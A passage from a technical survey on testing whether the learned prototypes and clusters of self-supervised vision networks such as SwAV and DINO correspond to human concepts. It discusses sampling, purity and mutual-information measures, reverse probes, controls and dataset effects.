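Prototypes can also be distinct without meaning anything. Random directions in the 256-dimensional space CARP used here are nearly always close to 90 degrees apart, so 65,536 random, untrained vectors would almost certainly all pass the 60-degree test.

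### What copies do to a percentage

Suppose a network has 1,000 prototypes, and 900 of them are identical and clearly match "dog". The other 100 are all different, and 20 of them clearly match a human concept. The share of clear matches is 92 percent (920 of 1,000) if we count every prototype, but about 21 percent (21 of 101) if we count the identical ones once.

Both figures are correct, but only the second measures how much of the network's variety people can recognise. Random sampling from the raw list doesn't help. A draw of 50 would contain about 45 copies of the dog prototype and five others, one of them clear, so the researcher would report about 46 clear prototypes out of 50.

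If the question is about images rather than prototypes, such as how often an archive's photographs fall into a recognisable cluster, each distinct prototype should count in proportion to the number of images assigned to it and its copies.

Copies can also lower the raw figure. *DINO as a von Mises-Fisher mixture model* (2024) reports that in one DINO network, 54,877 of the 65,536 prototypes were near-copies of a single vector, using a looser limit of about 26 degrees. That vector points directly away from the average of the image vectors, and no image has it as its best match. According to the paper, training pushes unused prototypes as far from the data as possible to reduce their effect on the loss. By raw count, at most 16 percent of this network's prototypes could therefore match a concept.

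A search for the nine images nearest a prototype will return nine images even if the network assigns no inputs to that prototype. If the prototype points away from the average image embedding, these will be the images least like the average, and a person might well find a theme in them. So it is worth checking how many inputs are assigned to a prototype before looking at its nearest images.

### Drawing the prototypes

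Many papers rely on a gallery of examples to support the claim that prototypes match concepts. For example, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) introduced SlotCon, a network that learns prototypes for image regions, in *Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning with Semantic Grouping*. They trained it with 256 prototypes on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They assigned every position in each of 5,000 validation images to its best-matching prototype and treated positions in the same image that shared a prototype as a segment. To illustrate a prototype, they showed the five segments most similar to it. From these galleries, which include animals, food, sports and buildings, they concluded that the prototypes "well bind to semantic meanings".

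The galleries show that some prototypes have recognisable nearest examples. Readers can't infer the proportion from them, because the published procedure has a rule for choosing segments but not for choosing prototypes. In the hypothetical network above, the chance that nine distinct prototypes drawn at random would all be clear is less than one in a million, but a researcher free to choose could fill two figures with nine clear prototypes each.

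A control experiment by Wen and colleagues supports their method of inspecting prototypes, because it shows that the method can produce a negative result. They retrained SlotCon with two identical crops of each photograph that differed only in colour and similar properties, then inspected the prototypes in the same way. Almost none had a recognisable meaning. Most picked out a region of similar shape at the same place in every picture, whatever the picture showed there, and a few picked out textures such as fur or cloudy sky.

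They also counted how often the network used each prototype in the validation images. Forty of the 256 had no segments. The most used prototype, for trees, appeared in 376 images, while one for skateboarders appeared in 44. A sample should include the unused prototypes and report them as a separate group, because leaving them out raises the share of clear prototypes without the reader knowing.

Rarely used prototypes also need care because two equally tidy rows of pictures can provide quite different amounts of evidence. Five segments are more than a tenth of those assigned to the skateboarder prototype, but little more than one percent of those assigned to the tree prototype. A researcher who wants to compare common and rare prototypes can sample from each group and weight the results by group size when combining them.

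The training data also affects what a random draw of prototypes will contain. Wen and colleagues found separate prototypes for foreheads, hands and elbows, and for tennis and surfing, while many animals had only one each. They suggest this is because people are so common in COCO. If a high share of the drawn prototypes are clear, that may be partly because many of them concern people.

How many prototypes to draw depends on the precision the claim needs. To estimate a share to within a margin *m*, nineteen times out of twenty, the standard formula is

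$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

The share *p* is unknown, so one uses 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample. A margin of ten percentage points then requires about 96 prototypes, and a margin of five points requires about 384. A sample of ten prototypes gives a margin of about 31 points.

The formula assumes a large number of prototypes, so a smaller set needs a smaller sample. With only 101 distinct prototypes, a sample of about 50 is enough for the ten-point margin, and DINO's 908 would need about 87. Researchers have to draw the sample from the list of distinct prototypes, with one representative for each group of copies, and they should do so before anyone sees the pictures.

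A small random sample can still be informative if the result is extreme. If nine randomly drawn prototypes are all clear, then probably more than 70 percent of all the prototypes are clear. This inference isn't valid if someone picked the nine by hand.

### Choosing examples for a prototype

Much of the research on whether the highest-scoring inputs make good examples concerns neurons, the single units of a network. The same question applies to prototypes, which also give every input a score. In a common test, people judge whether a description fits a neuron's top inputs. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) concludes that this test measures only recall, the share of strongly activating inputs that contain the described concept. For a prototype, this amounts to the purity of the highest-scoring inputs in its cluster.

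Testing a description only on a prototype's top-scoring inputs can't show whether the description is too broad. If those inputs were all zebras, "animal" would fit them as well as "zebra", even though the prototype gives low scores to nearly every other animal.

The inputs that activate a unit most may also account for very little of what it does. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), the 15 most activating images accounted on average for about 0.26 percent of a neuron's total effect, and the top 100 for about 1.5 percent. These images matter more than average ones, but nearly all of the effect comes from images that a gallery of top examples would leave out. The exact percentages may differ for prototypes.

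The top-ranked inputs also depend on the dataset. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined a neuron in BERT, a language model, whose top sentences in one dataset all seemed to be about song titles. Its top sentences from Wikipedia had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third meaning. Each set looked convincing by itself. The paper recommends using several datasets. For a zebra prototype, this could mean adding holiday photographs and pictures of fabrics to ImageNet.

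The images most similar to a prototype are still useful for guessing what it might mean. A test of that guess should include images from the whole range of similarity scores, including the weakest members of the cluster and some images just outside it. People can then judge these images in experiments like those described in a later section.

If the sample contains more top images than a random draw would, the calculation has to correct for it. For example, a researcher inspects the top 20 images in a cluster of 400 and a random 20 of the other 380, and finds zebras in all of the first group and half of the second. The top 20 alone would give an estimate of 100 percent zebras, and counting all 40 images equally would give 30 out of 40, or 75 percent. But each image in the second group represents 19 images, so the corrected estimate for the cluster is 20 + 190 = 210 zebra images out of 400,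 or 52.5 percent.

Drawing images at random from the whole collection is inefficient when the concept is rare. If one image in a thousand shows a zebra, 300 random images will contain none about 74 percent of the time. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, which measures how well a description matches a neuron's activations over all inputs. They drew images more often if they were likely to affect the result, based on the neuron's activation and an estimate from SigLIP, an image-and-text model, of whether the concept was present. They then weighted the images to correct for the uneven sampling. This reached the same accuracy as uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. Sampling by activation alone worked less well but still beat uniform sampling, so the method can be used without a second model.

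### Filtering the examples before display

Some researchers filter the top images before showing them. In *Prototypes of the Mind*, Chen, Ahn and Tsao (2026) used prototypes to study how the human brain responds to pictures. They trained a small network to rewrite DINOv3's patch vectors as combinations of 1,000 new prototypes, with at most 128 active at each position. They then predicted brain activity from how strongly each picture activated the prototypes.

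Each prototype was illustrated with the 50 COCO images that had the highest average activation. An optional step grouped these images by the similarity of their vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and selected 20 that both activated the prototype strongly and were representative of a shared concept.

This step can make a mixed prototype look coherent. Suppose the top 50 images contain 25 zebras, 15 pedestrian crossings and ten unrelated pictures. CLIP puts the zebras close together, the program picks 20 images from that group, and the page shows only zebras, although they were just half of the candidates. Even 20 zebras out of 50 would have been enough to fill the page.

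CLIP is also an awkward filter because its training on captions favours groups that people have words for. It therefore brings in the human categories that the prototype is supposed to match by itself. A prototype that responds to stripes of any kind could look like a zebra prototype after filtering if zebras were the largest nameable group among its top images.

Chen and colleagues disclose the filtering step, say it was only for visualisation, and compare the galleries with and without it in an appendix. They report that the filter changed some of the images but not the prototypes' meanings, such as frontal faces, sports scenes and text. The comparison covers the four prototypes with the largest weights for particular brain regions. Selecting them by weight is better than hand-picking, but they aren't a random sample of the 1,000 prototypes.

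Choosing prototypes by weight also meant including some that didn't fit expectations. Many of the prototypes with the largest weights for a brain region that responds to written words showed food. The paper suggests that food shares visual patterns with strings of letters.

In a further control, the top images for principal components, the directions along which DINOv3's features vary most, showed no coherent meaning. The main text describes the same pipeline for selecting these images, but the appendix describes them as the 20 with the highest values. If they didn't go through the CLIP filter, the filter could account for some of the difference between the components and the prototypes.

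Chen and colleagues also report evidence that doesn't depend on the galleries. They trained an image generator to rebuild pictures from their prototype activations, then set the activations of 20 face-related prototypes to zero. The faces disappeared from the rebuilt pictures, while most of the rest remained. This is evidence that the 20 prototypes together represent faces, but any one of them could still respond to other things too.

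A filtered gallery is much easier to judge if the caption gives the size of the group the filter kept. Twenty images from that group could look the same whether it contains 45 of the top 50 candidates or only 22, but the candidates are fairly uniform in the first case and mixed in the second.

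## Comparing prototypes with labelled concepts

When images are already labelled, checking a membership claim mostly means looking up the labels of the images assigned to the prototype and counting them. But there are several ways to summarise the counts, and the same cluster can look excellent by one measure and poor by another.

### Counting labels in one cluster

Take a collection of 10,000 images, of which 200 show zebras. One cluster holds 100 images: 80 zebras, 10 horses and 10 pedestrian crossings.

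Majority purity is the share of images in the cluster that have its most common label, here 80/100 = 0.80. Coverage is the share of all zebra images that fall in the cluster, 80/200 = 0.40. Overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of zebra images in the cluster divided by the number of images that are in the cluster, show zebras, or both, here 80/(100 + 200 − 80) = 0.36.

Entropy purity takes every label in the cluster into account. If *p*<sub>l</sub> is the share of the cluster with label *l*, and *L* is the number of labels in the whole label set, it is

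$$1-\frac{H}{\ln L},\qquad H=-\sum_l p_l\ln p_l.$$

The entropy *H* measures the uncertainty about the label of an image drawn from the cluster. For the zebra cluster, it is 0.64 nats. With 1,000 labels, the largest possible value is ln 1,000 = 6.91 nats, so the entropy purity is about 0.91.

Some other clusters from the same collection show what each number hides.

| Cluster | Majority purity | Entropy purity | Coverage | Overlap |
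|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 zebras, 10 horses, 10 crossings | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 80 zebras, 20 images with 20 other labels | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 50 zebras, 50 crossings | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 72 zebras | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 200 zebras, 350 images spread evenly over 35 other labels | 0.36 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Majority purity does not depend on what the other 20 images are, so the first two clusters get the same score. Entropy purity gives them different scores, but with a large label set it is high for almost any cluster with few labels. The cluster that is half crossings scores 0.90, almost as high as the first cluster, with 80 zebras, at 0.91. If the label set had only zebra, horse and crossing, the first cluster would score 0.42 with the same images. An entropy purity is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper gives the number of labels.

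Neither kind of purity accounts for the 120 zebras outside the cluster. Coverage does, but a cluster containing the entire collection would have perfect coverage. Overlap falls both when a cluster includes other images and when it misses zebras, but the score doesn't distinguish between the two, and three quite different clusters in the table score 0.36. Overlap also limits how high small clusters can score. A cluster of 100 images can't score above 0.50 here, even if all of them are zebras. Purity and coverage reported together are more informative than overlap alone.

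All of these numbers need to be reported with the base rate. Zebras make up 2 percent of this collection, so they are 40 times as common in the cluster as in the collection as a whole. In a reserve's archive where 80 percent of the photographs show zebras, a random sample would also have a majority purity of about 0.80.

The labels may also not be enough to determine which concept a prototype matches. "Equine" fits the 90 images of zebras and horses, and "striped" fits the 90 images of zebras and crossings. The two concepts have equal purity, and both have higher purity than "zebra".

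### Matching single units to concepts

Network Dissection labels the individual units of convolutional networks by applying the overlap measure to the pixels inside images. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), Zhou, Bau and colleagues assembled a collection called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most concepts, the labels mark exactly which pixels show them.

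For each unit, the program records the activation at every position in every image and sets a threshold that only 0.5 percent of these values exceed. It enlarges each activation map to image size, marks the area above the threshold, and computes how much this area overlaps with each concept's area, summed over the images. The unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if their overlap exceeds 0.04.

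That threshold is low. If the marked area and the concept's area are the same size, they pass when they overlap by about 8 percent of each area. The best detectors for buses and aeroplanes scored above 0.25. Zhou, Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They also asked people whether the labels fitted the image patches that activated each unit most. For the last convolutional layer, labels from Network Dissection got 71 percent positive votes, and human-written labels got 91 percent. Network Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", which is the same problem as with the zebra prototype.

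Twelve of the networks were self-supervised, trained on tasks such as colouring grey photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles or putting video frames in order. They had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than networks trained on labels. The network trained to colour photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its inputs were all grey. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all but one of the twelve used AlexNet, an architecture from 2012, or something derived from it, and their training tasks are very different from those of SwAV and DINO.

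The method still works for patch prototypes if a map of similarity to the prototype replaces the activation map, but its random rotation control needs more thought. Zhou, Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of 256 units at random, so that each new unit was a random mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer contained the same information, and a network retrained on top of it reached 51.7 percent accuracy, against 51.9 percent without the rotation. But the rotated units matched 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. The concepts had been aligned with particular units, and an arbitrary direction in the same space was much less likely to match one.

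The equivalent of a rotation control for prototypes is to keep the encoder's vectors and replace the prototypes with random ones. Rotating the vectors and the prototypes together would test nothing, because it leaves every distance, and so every cluster, unchanged.

### Linear probes

A probe is a simple predictor trained to read a labelled concept from a representation. A linear probe for "zebra" learns a vector of weights *w* and an offset *b*, and predicts "zebra" when *w* · *x* + *b* is positive, where *x* is the network's vector for the image. The network stays frozen, and the probe's accuracy on new images measures how easily the concept can be read from the representation. Linear probing remains a standard test of new networks. *DINOv3* (2025), for example, applies it to frozen patch vectors to label image regions and estimate depth.

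The probe learns a flat boundary between zebras and everything else without using the prototypes. It could be nearly perfect even if zebras were scattered over five prototypes, each shared with horses. A good probe is therefore evidence that the encoder separates zebras from other things, which is a weaker claim than any about a particular prototype.

Accuracy is also a poor score for a rare concept. In the collection above, a probe that always predicts "no zebra" is right 98 percent of the time. Testing many concepts also requires many probes, and there is no obvious way to combine their scores. Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022) point out in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing* that a simple average ignores that some concepts are harder to predict than others.

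### Mutual information and chance

Mutual information gives one number for a whole clustering. It measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when one learns another. For clusters *C* and labels *Y*,

$$I(C;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid C)=H(C)-H(C\mid Y),$$

where *H*(*Y* | *C*) is the average uncertainty about an image's label that remains when one knows its cluster.

In the zebra example, the uncertainty about whether a random image shows a zebra is 0.098 nats. Knowing whether the image is in the cluster reduces this by 29 percent, to 0.070 nats. Knowing whether the image shows a zebra halves the uncertainty about whether it is in the cluster. Both reductions are 0.028 nats, but the percentages differ because the cluster is smaller than the category, so there is less uncertainty about it to begin with. Papers normalise mutual information in several ways, so "normalised mutual information"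 can mean different things.

Mutual information also goes up as clusters get smaller. If each image had a cluster to itself, the cluster would determine the label completely and the score would be as high as possible, although nothing had been grouped. Adjusted mutual information corrects for this. In the version that Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, use, it is

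$$\mathrm{AMI}=\frac{I(C;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\max(H(C),H(Y))-\mathbb{E}[I]},$$

where 𝔼[*I*] is the average mutual information of random groupings with the same cluster sizes.

For example, a program might sort four photographs, two of zebras and two of tigers, into two clusters of two. A random sort puts the zebras together one time in three, which gives mutual information of ln 2 nats between clusters and labels. Otherwise each cluster gets one of each animal and the mutual information is zero, so the average is a third of ln 2. After adjusting for this chance average, the right clustering scores 1, a mixed one scores −0.5, and random sorting averages 0. With one image per cluster, the adjusted score is also 0 because random reassignment gives the same mutual information as the original.

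### The reverse probe

Laina and colleagues reverse the usual linear probe, which predicts labels from vectors, and predict clusters from labels. They run k-means on a network's vectors to get *K* clusters. Each image also has a list of concepts *y*, with a 1 for each concept that is present, such as zebra or grass, and a 0 for each that is absent. A linear model takes this list and gives a probability *q*(*c* | *y*) for every cluster *c*. If the clusters follow human concepts, someone who knows only the concepts in an image should be able to say which cluster it is in.

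The probe's error gives a bound on the mutual information. *H*(*C*) is easy to compute from the cluster sizes. *H*(*C* | *Y*) is the average of −ln *p*(*C* | *Y*), where *p* is the true probability of a cluster given the concepts, and nobody knows *p*. But one can compare it with the probe's average loss, which has *q* in its place:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\ln q]-\mathbb{E}[-\ln p]=-\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{q}{p}\right]\ \ge\ 1-\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\right]\ \ge\ 0.$$

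The first inequality holds because ln *x* is never greater than *x* − 1. The second holds because, for any given list of concepts, averaging *q*/*p* over clusters drawn with probability *p* just adds up the probe's probabilities *q*, and these can't total more than one. So the probe's loss is never smaller than the true conditional entropy, and

$$I(C;Y)\ \ge\ H(C)-\mathbb{E}[-\ln q(C\mid Y)].$$

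With 1,000 equally large clusters, *H*(*C*) is 6.91 nats. If the probe's average loss is 2 nats, the labels carry at least 4.91 nats of information about the clusters, or 71 percent of the total. A more powerful probe might find more. The bound requires the loss on the whole population of images, so Laina and colleagues estimate that loss on images held out of training. On the training images, the probe could lower its loss by memorising, which would make the estimate of the information too high.

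Their toy example shows the advantage of the reversal. Each item is a red or blue square or circle, and the encoder forms four tight clusters, one for each combination of colour and shape. The clusters are easy to name, but in one of the two layouts no straight line separates red from blue, and a linear probe for colour falls to 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing.

One layout that has this property puts the clusters at the corners of a square:

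| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | red squares | blue circles |
| Bottom | blue squares | red circles |

A vertical line separates the shapes perfectly, but each colour occupies two opposite corners. A line that cuts off one corner would get the colour right for three of the four clusters. But the usual training loss treats the corners symmetrically, and its minimum is a probe that ignores position and gets only 50 percent right.

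The reverse probe can predict the correct cluster in this example. It can give each cluster a weight of 5 for its own colour and 5 for its own shape. A red square then scores 10 for the red-square cluster, 5 for each of the two clusters that share one property with it, and 0 for the blue-circle cluster. The softmax turns these scores into a probability of about 99 percent for the correct cluster. This is enough to support the claim that the encoder has a cluster for "red square", even though it has no separate direction for "red".

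The reverse probe also detects random splits within a category, which purity misses. If a network scatters its zebras at random over three clusters, each cluster can have a purity of 1, but no label predicts which of the three a zebra will be in. With 1,000 equally common categories all split this way, the labels would account for only 86 percent of the uncertainty about the clusters. If the zebras were instead split by whether a person is in the picture, a label for "person" would account for the rest.

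### What the reverse probe found

Laina and colleagues tested about two dozen methods on ImageNet, with *K* fixed at 1,000. ImageNet's own labels give only one category per image, so they added concepts by running classifiers trained on other labelled datasets. These concepts covered hundreds of everyday objects, 365 kinds of place, materials such as wood and brick, textures, colours, the presence of text, and photographic style. They report averages over five clusterings of each network, although an appendix states that they chose the best of five k-means runs. The discrepancy matters little because the scores varied by less than half a point.

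| Network | Linear probe accuracy (%) | AMI of predicted and actual clusters (× 100) | Reverse probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2, 200 epochs | 67.7 | 56.1 | 47.5 |
| PCL-v2, 200 epochs | 67.6 | 62.1 | 53.7 |
| DINO | 75.3 | 61.2 | 55.3 |
| SwAV, 800 epochs | 75.3 | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DeepCluster-v2, 800 epochs | 75.2 | 62.1 | 57.0 |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.6 | 64.5 | 59.6 |
| Trained with labels | – | 78.8 | 76.2 |
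| DINO, vision transformer | 78.2 | 76.7 | 73.0 |
| Vision transformer trained with labels | – | 93.1 | 92.0 |

The first seven networks share a convolutional architecture, ResNet-50. An epoch is one pass through the training data. MoCo is a contrastive method, which trains a network to give two views of the same image similar representations and different images dissimilar ones. PCL, which adds clustering to a contrastive loss, scores well above MoCo-v2 at the same linear accuracy. Laina and colleagues conclude that methods that use clustering in training generally produce more interpretable representations than other methods of similar accuracy.

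Exceptions include SwAV and DINO, the two best-known methods with learned prototypes, which scored a little lower than their linear accuracy would suggest. MoCo-v3, which has no prototypes, beat every other self-supervised ResNet-50 on three of the four measures. Longer training raised the accuracy of DeepCluster-v2 and SwAV but did not make them more interpretable by this measure.

The networks trained with labels had an advantage because the concepts given to the probe included the ImageNet categories those networks had learned. Their scores are therefore more useful as a reference point than as a fair comparison.

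All of these scores are for k-means clusters computed after training, so they don't show whether a network's own prototypes match concepts. An appendix includes a small comparison of the two. SeLa, which learns to assign images to 3,000 clusters of roughly equal size, did worse with its own assignments (29.2 percent reverse probe accuracy) than with k-means on the same vectors (33.1 percent). Laina and colleagues attribute this to the equal sizes. SCAN, which fine-tunes its clusters in a separate stage, did better with its own assignments (62.1 percent) than with k-means (54.2 percent). SwAV also pushes towards equal sizes, so its prototypes may well match concepts less closely than its k-means scores suggest, though the paper doesn't test this.

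Object labels alone did not fully explain the clusters' structure. Starting from ImageNet's categories, Laina and colleagues added one group of concepts at a time and recorded the gain in normalised mutual information. For SwAV, extra object labels added 2.4 points, materials 2.0 and scenes 1.9. Two MoCo-v2 clusters both consisted of pictures labelled "French horn" but differed in whether the pictures showed a person. Other pairs differed in whether birds were flying or perched, or whether fruit was whole or cut.

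The extra labels hardly mattered for MoCo-v3, the best network. Scenes added 0.3 points and materials 0.2, while textures took away 0.4. True mutual information can't fall when you add labels, so the drop means that the probe generalised less well with more inputs. Gains of a few tenths of a point are probably too small to interpret.

### Newer networks

The reverse probe results are from 2022 and don't cover recent pre-trained networks. Later studies of DINOv2 and DINOv3 use simpler measures but find closer matches, at least under good conditions.

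In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) clustered wildlife photographs of 30 mammal and 30 bird species, with 200 images per species, each cropped to the animal. They scored the results with the V-measure, which is 1 for a perfect match and combines homogeneity (whether each cluster contains one species) with completeness (whether each species stays in one cluster). Across many combinations of methods, DINOv3 averaged 0.82 and DINOv2 0.77. CLIP, SigLIP and BioCLIP 2 averaged between 0.60 and 0.65, even though BioCLIP 2 was trained specifically on species.

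The best method that didn't need the number of species in advance scored 0.94 with DINOv3. On average, it found 33 clusters of birds and 37 of mammals, where the true number was 30 each. Before clustering, it reduced the 1,280-dimensional vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps near neighbours together but distorts larger distances and densities. Markoff and colleagues warn that the clusters then partly reflect the projection. Their result shows that the species can be recovered from DINOv3's vectors. It does not show that the species form clusters in the representation space itself, let alone around the network's own prototypes.

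Gemsboks, porcupines and ostriches each had one pure cluster. Some of the mismatches are easy to understand. Least weasels split into about two clusters, apparently because their coats are brown in summer and white in winter. Wolves shared clusters with black-backed jackals, and the takahē, a flightless bird from New Zealand, shared clusters with the closely related swamphen.

Markoff and colleagues also used a method that splits the species much more finely, and one of them inspected 643 of the resulting clusters. Nearly all contained only one species. In 26 percent, the images shared a visible biological trait, such as age, sex or dark fur, and in another 20 percent they shared a feature of the picture, such as infrared light or snow. The inspector identified no shared trait in the rest. Scoring by species label would count a cluster of wolves in snow as a perfect match for "wolf", although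 snow is what distinguishes it from the other wolf clusters. Because only one person inspected the clusters, it is unclear how closely someone else would agree with these percentages.

Patches are harder to compare with labelled concepts. In *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding*, Yu, Franzen and colleagues (2026) grouped patch vectors from eight self-supervised networks into 27 clusters and matched these one to one with 27 classes in COCO-Stuff, a collection of images with a label for every pixel. The matching maximises total overlap, so every cluster gets a class name, even if it fits that class poorly. In the large version of DINOv3, the clusters named "ceiling" and "floor" covered the top and bottom of pictures regardless of what was there.

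To measure this, Yu and colleagues computed the mutual information between a patch's cluster and its position in the image. They compared it with the same figure for the true labels, which also depend on position because, for example, the sky is usually at the top. Across networks and layers, clusters that depended more on position tended to match the classes less well, with a correlation of −0.59. This check takes little compute and can be used on any patch prototype. The prototype's name is doubtful if position predicts the cluster better than it predicts the named concept.

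Details of the procedure can matter as much as the choice of network. Taking DINOv3's final patch vectors after the last normalisation step instead of just before it raised the overlap score by about 15 points. A larger network could also score lower because it groups things differently. With 97 clusters, one version of DINOv2 separated cats from bears and elephants, while a larger version put the faces of different animals in one cluster, their legs in another and their necks in a third. "Face" is as much a human concept as "cat", but COCO-Stuff has no class for it, so a cluster of faces doesn't count as a match.

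Networks match broad human categories more easily than they reproduce the finer relations between objects. Takahashi and colleagues compared 27 networks with human judgments about pictures of 1,854 objects, using odd-one-out choices. When they clustered the networks' vectors, contrastive self-supervised networks matched broad human categories such as animals, tools and vehicles about as well as networks trained with labels, and far better than untrained ones. They count a network trained with SwAV's method as contrastive. A network trained to fill in missing pixels did poorly.

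They then tried to identify each object from the pattern of distances alone, by aligning the network's distances between objects with people's. This identified about 20 percent of the objects for some CLIP networks. The self-supervised networks stayed at chance, and even the best of many attempts identified only 1.5 percent. This doesn't contradict the wildlife results, because those concern which category something belongs to, while the alignment test concerns how similar objects are to one another.

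Kataoka, Nagano and Oizumi (2025), in *Exploring Internal Representation of Self-Supervised Networks*, found a closer match on a smaller problem. They trained a contrastive network on half of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100, a set of tiny photographs, and measured how often it confused pairs of the other 50. Grouping the categories by these confusions mostly recovered the broader classes that people had defined, such as large carnivores. On ten everyday categories from another dataset, the network's errors correlated with those of 2,750 people at 0.8 to 0.9. Each "prototype" in this study is an average of ten labelled images from one category, computed after training. Because the labels tie each prototype to a category from the start, these results don't show whether learned prototypes would match the categories without labels.

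### Controls

A match with labels is only impressive if something meaningless would score lower, and there are several meaningless things to try.

The simplest way to estimate chance purity is to shuffle the labels among the images and repeat the whole analysis. If the collection of 10,000 images has 50 labels with 200 images each, a random set of 100 images will contain about two of each label on average, but the most common label will usually appear five to seven times. Because purity is calculated from the most common label, chance purity is about 0.06 rather than 0.02. It is higher for small clusters. Five unrelated images have a purity of at least 0.2, even if all their labels differ. Adjusted mutual information already corrects for chance across a whole clustering, but the purity of a single prototype does not include this correction.

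Testing an untrained encoder shows how much of the match comes from the images and the architecture. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (2024) reports how well clusters agree with the labels of many datasets. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with random weights scored 3 and one trained with DINO scored 47. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the random network scored 37, clustering the raw pixels scored 54, and DINO scored 70. A score of 50 would therefore be good on ImageNet but worse than clustering raw pixels on MNIST. Untrained networks can also do surprisingly well when a machine describes their clusters, so this control is useful there too.

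Replacing the learned prototypes with random vectors, while keeping the trained encoder, shows how much the prototypes contribute beyond the encoder's representation. If the clusters around the random vectors are nearly as pure, the encoder places images of the same concept, such as zebras, close together, and training the prototypes added little. SwAV reached almost the same accuracy with random prototypes as with learned ones, so this comparison should be routine.

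Probes need their own control, because a probe can learn a task that the representation doesn't make easy. With 2,048 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 2,000 images perfectly, including a random one. Testing on new images removes most but not all of this problem. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks for probes of language models. They gave each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed on new sentences only by memorising each word's label. The relevant measure is selectivity, the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

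The idea transfers easily to images. To test whether an encoder represents "striped", one can train one probe to pick out ImageNet's striped categories, say 50 of them, and a second to pick out 50 categories chosen at random. If the second probe does nearly as well, the first may have learned only a list of categories. Reverse probes need the same control, since they too can memorise which label goes with which cluster.

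Finally, comparisons need to use the same number of clusters, *K*. Laina and colleagues found that mutual information rises with *K*, though the ranking of methods stays mostly the same from 1,000 clusters upwards. Normalising the mutual information doesn't make results at different values of *K* comparable. When they tested MoCo-v2 on photographs of places, going from 500 to 1,000 clusters left normalised mutual information nearly unchanged (54.4 and 54.8) but lowered the reverse probe's accuracy from 41 to 34 percent. For learned prototypes, the relevant *K* is the number of distinct prototypes that receive images.

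### Missing labels and the choice of dataset

A comparison with labels cannot find a concept that nobody labelled. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, where a unit that matches a concept absent from Broden won't score well. The pair of French horn clusters looked like an arbitrary split until a label for "person" was available. A low score can therefore mean that the cluster is a jumble or that the right label is missing, and people may find a cluster coherent even when its purity is low. A cluster with a high score may still match a narrower concept than its label, as with the wolves in snow.

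Adding labels by machine, as Laina and colleagues did, reduces this problem, but the classifier that supplies the labels may have learned the same shortcut as the encoder. For example, it may apply the label "savannah" in response to zebras. If the encoder also responds to zebras, the two will agree, and their agreement will look like evidence of a human concept. A sample of the machine labels is worth checking by hand, particularly those the result depends on most.

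The choice of images matters as much as the choice of labels. Suppose the original collection had 50 images of pedestrian crossings, of which the zebra prototype attracted ten. Someone now adds 450 photographs of crossings from city streets, and the prototype attracts a fifth of those as well. The cluster then holds 80 zebras, 10 horses and 100 crossings. Its purity has dropped from 0.80 to 0.53 and its majority label has changed from "zebra" to "crossing", even though the prototype itself has not changed. Coverage of the zebras is still 0.40, because it depends only on the share of zebra images that the prototype attracts.

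Real collections produce effects of this size. Markoff and colleagues replaced the 200 images per species with counts ranging from a few dozen to several thousand, which is closer to what wildlife cameras deliver. With the same method and network, the number of bird clusters rose from 33 to 415, and the V-measure fell from 0.95 to 0.78. Most of this change came from splitting common species into several clusters. Raising the minimum cluster size brought the V-measure back to 0.95 but lost species with few pictures.

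How well a network's clusters match the same concepts can vary greatly between datasets. In *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders*, a DINO network scored 70 on handwritten digits but 5 on SVHN, which contains the same ten digits photographed on house numbers. Someone who tested only the handwritten digits would conclude that the network clusters images by digit.

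Laina and colleagues ran a stricter version of this test. They took reverse probes trained on ImageNet to match concepts with clusters and applied them, without retraining, to ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles and in unusual places. Accuracy fell from 47 to 20 percent for DeepCluster-v2 and from 40 to 13 percent for MoCo-v2. Part of the drop may come from the classifiers that supplied the concepts, which were also applied to unfamiliar pictures. Either way, a rule such as "pictures of chairs go to cluster 212" held much better for typical photographs of chairs than for chairs in general.

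In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same models with different labelled datasets and got markedly different concepts. They recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. That is sound advice for finding out what a prototype does in ordinary use, but such a dataset will contain few of the look-alikes needed to tell a prototype's possible meanings apart. It makes sense to use two sets, one like the training data and one built from look-alikes, and to report purity and coverage separately for each.

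## Speech clusters and phonemes

With images, a low match can mean either that a cluster is jumbled or that a label is missing. Speech labels are much closer to complete. Linguists describe each language with a short list of phonemes, the sounds that distinguish its words. English "bag" and "beg", for example, differ in one phoneme. Every moment of a recording belongs to some phoneme or to silence, so a researcher can count how often each cluster coincides with each phoneme across the whole recording.

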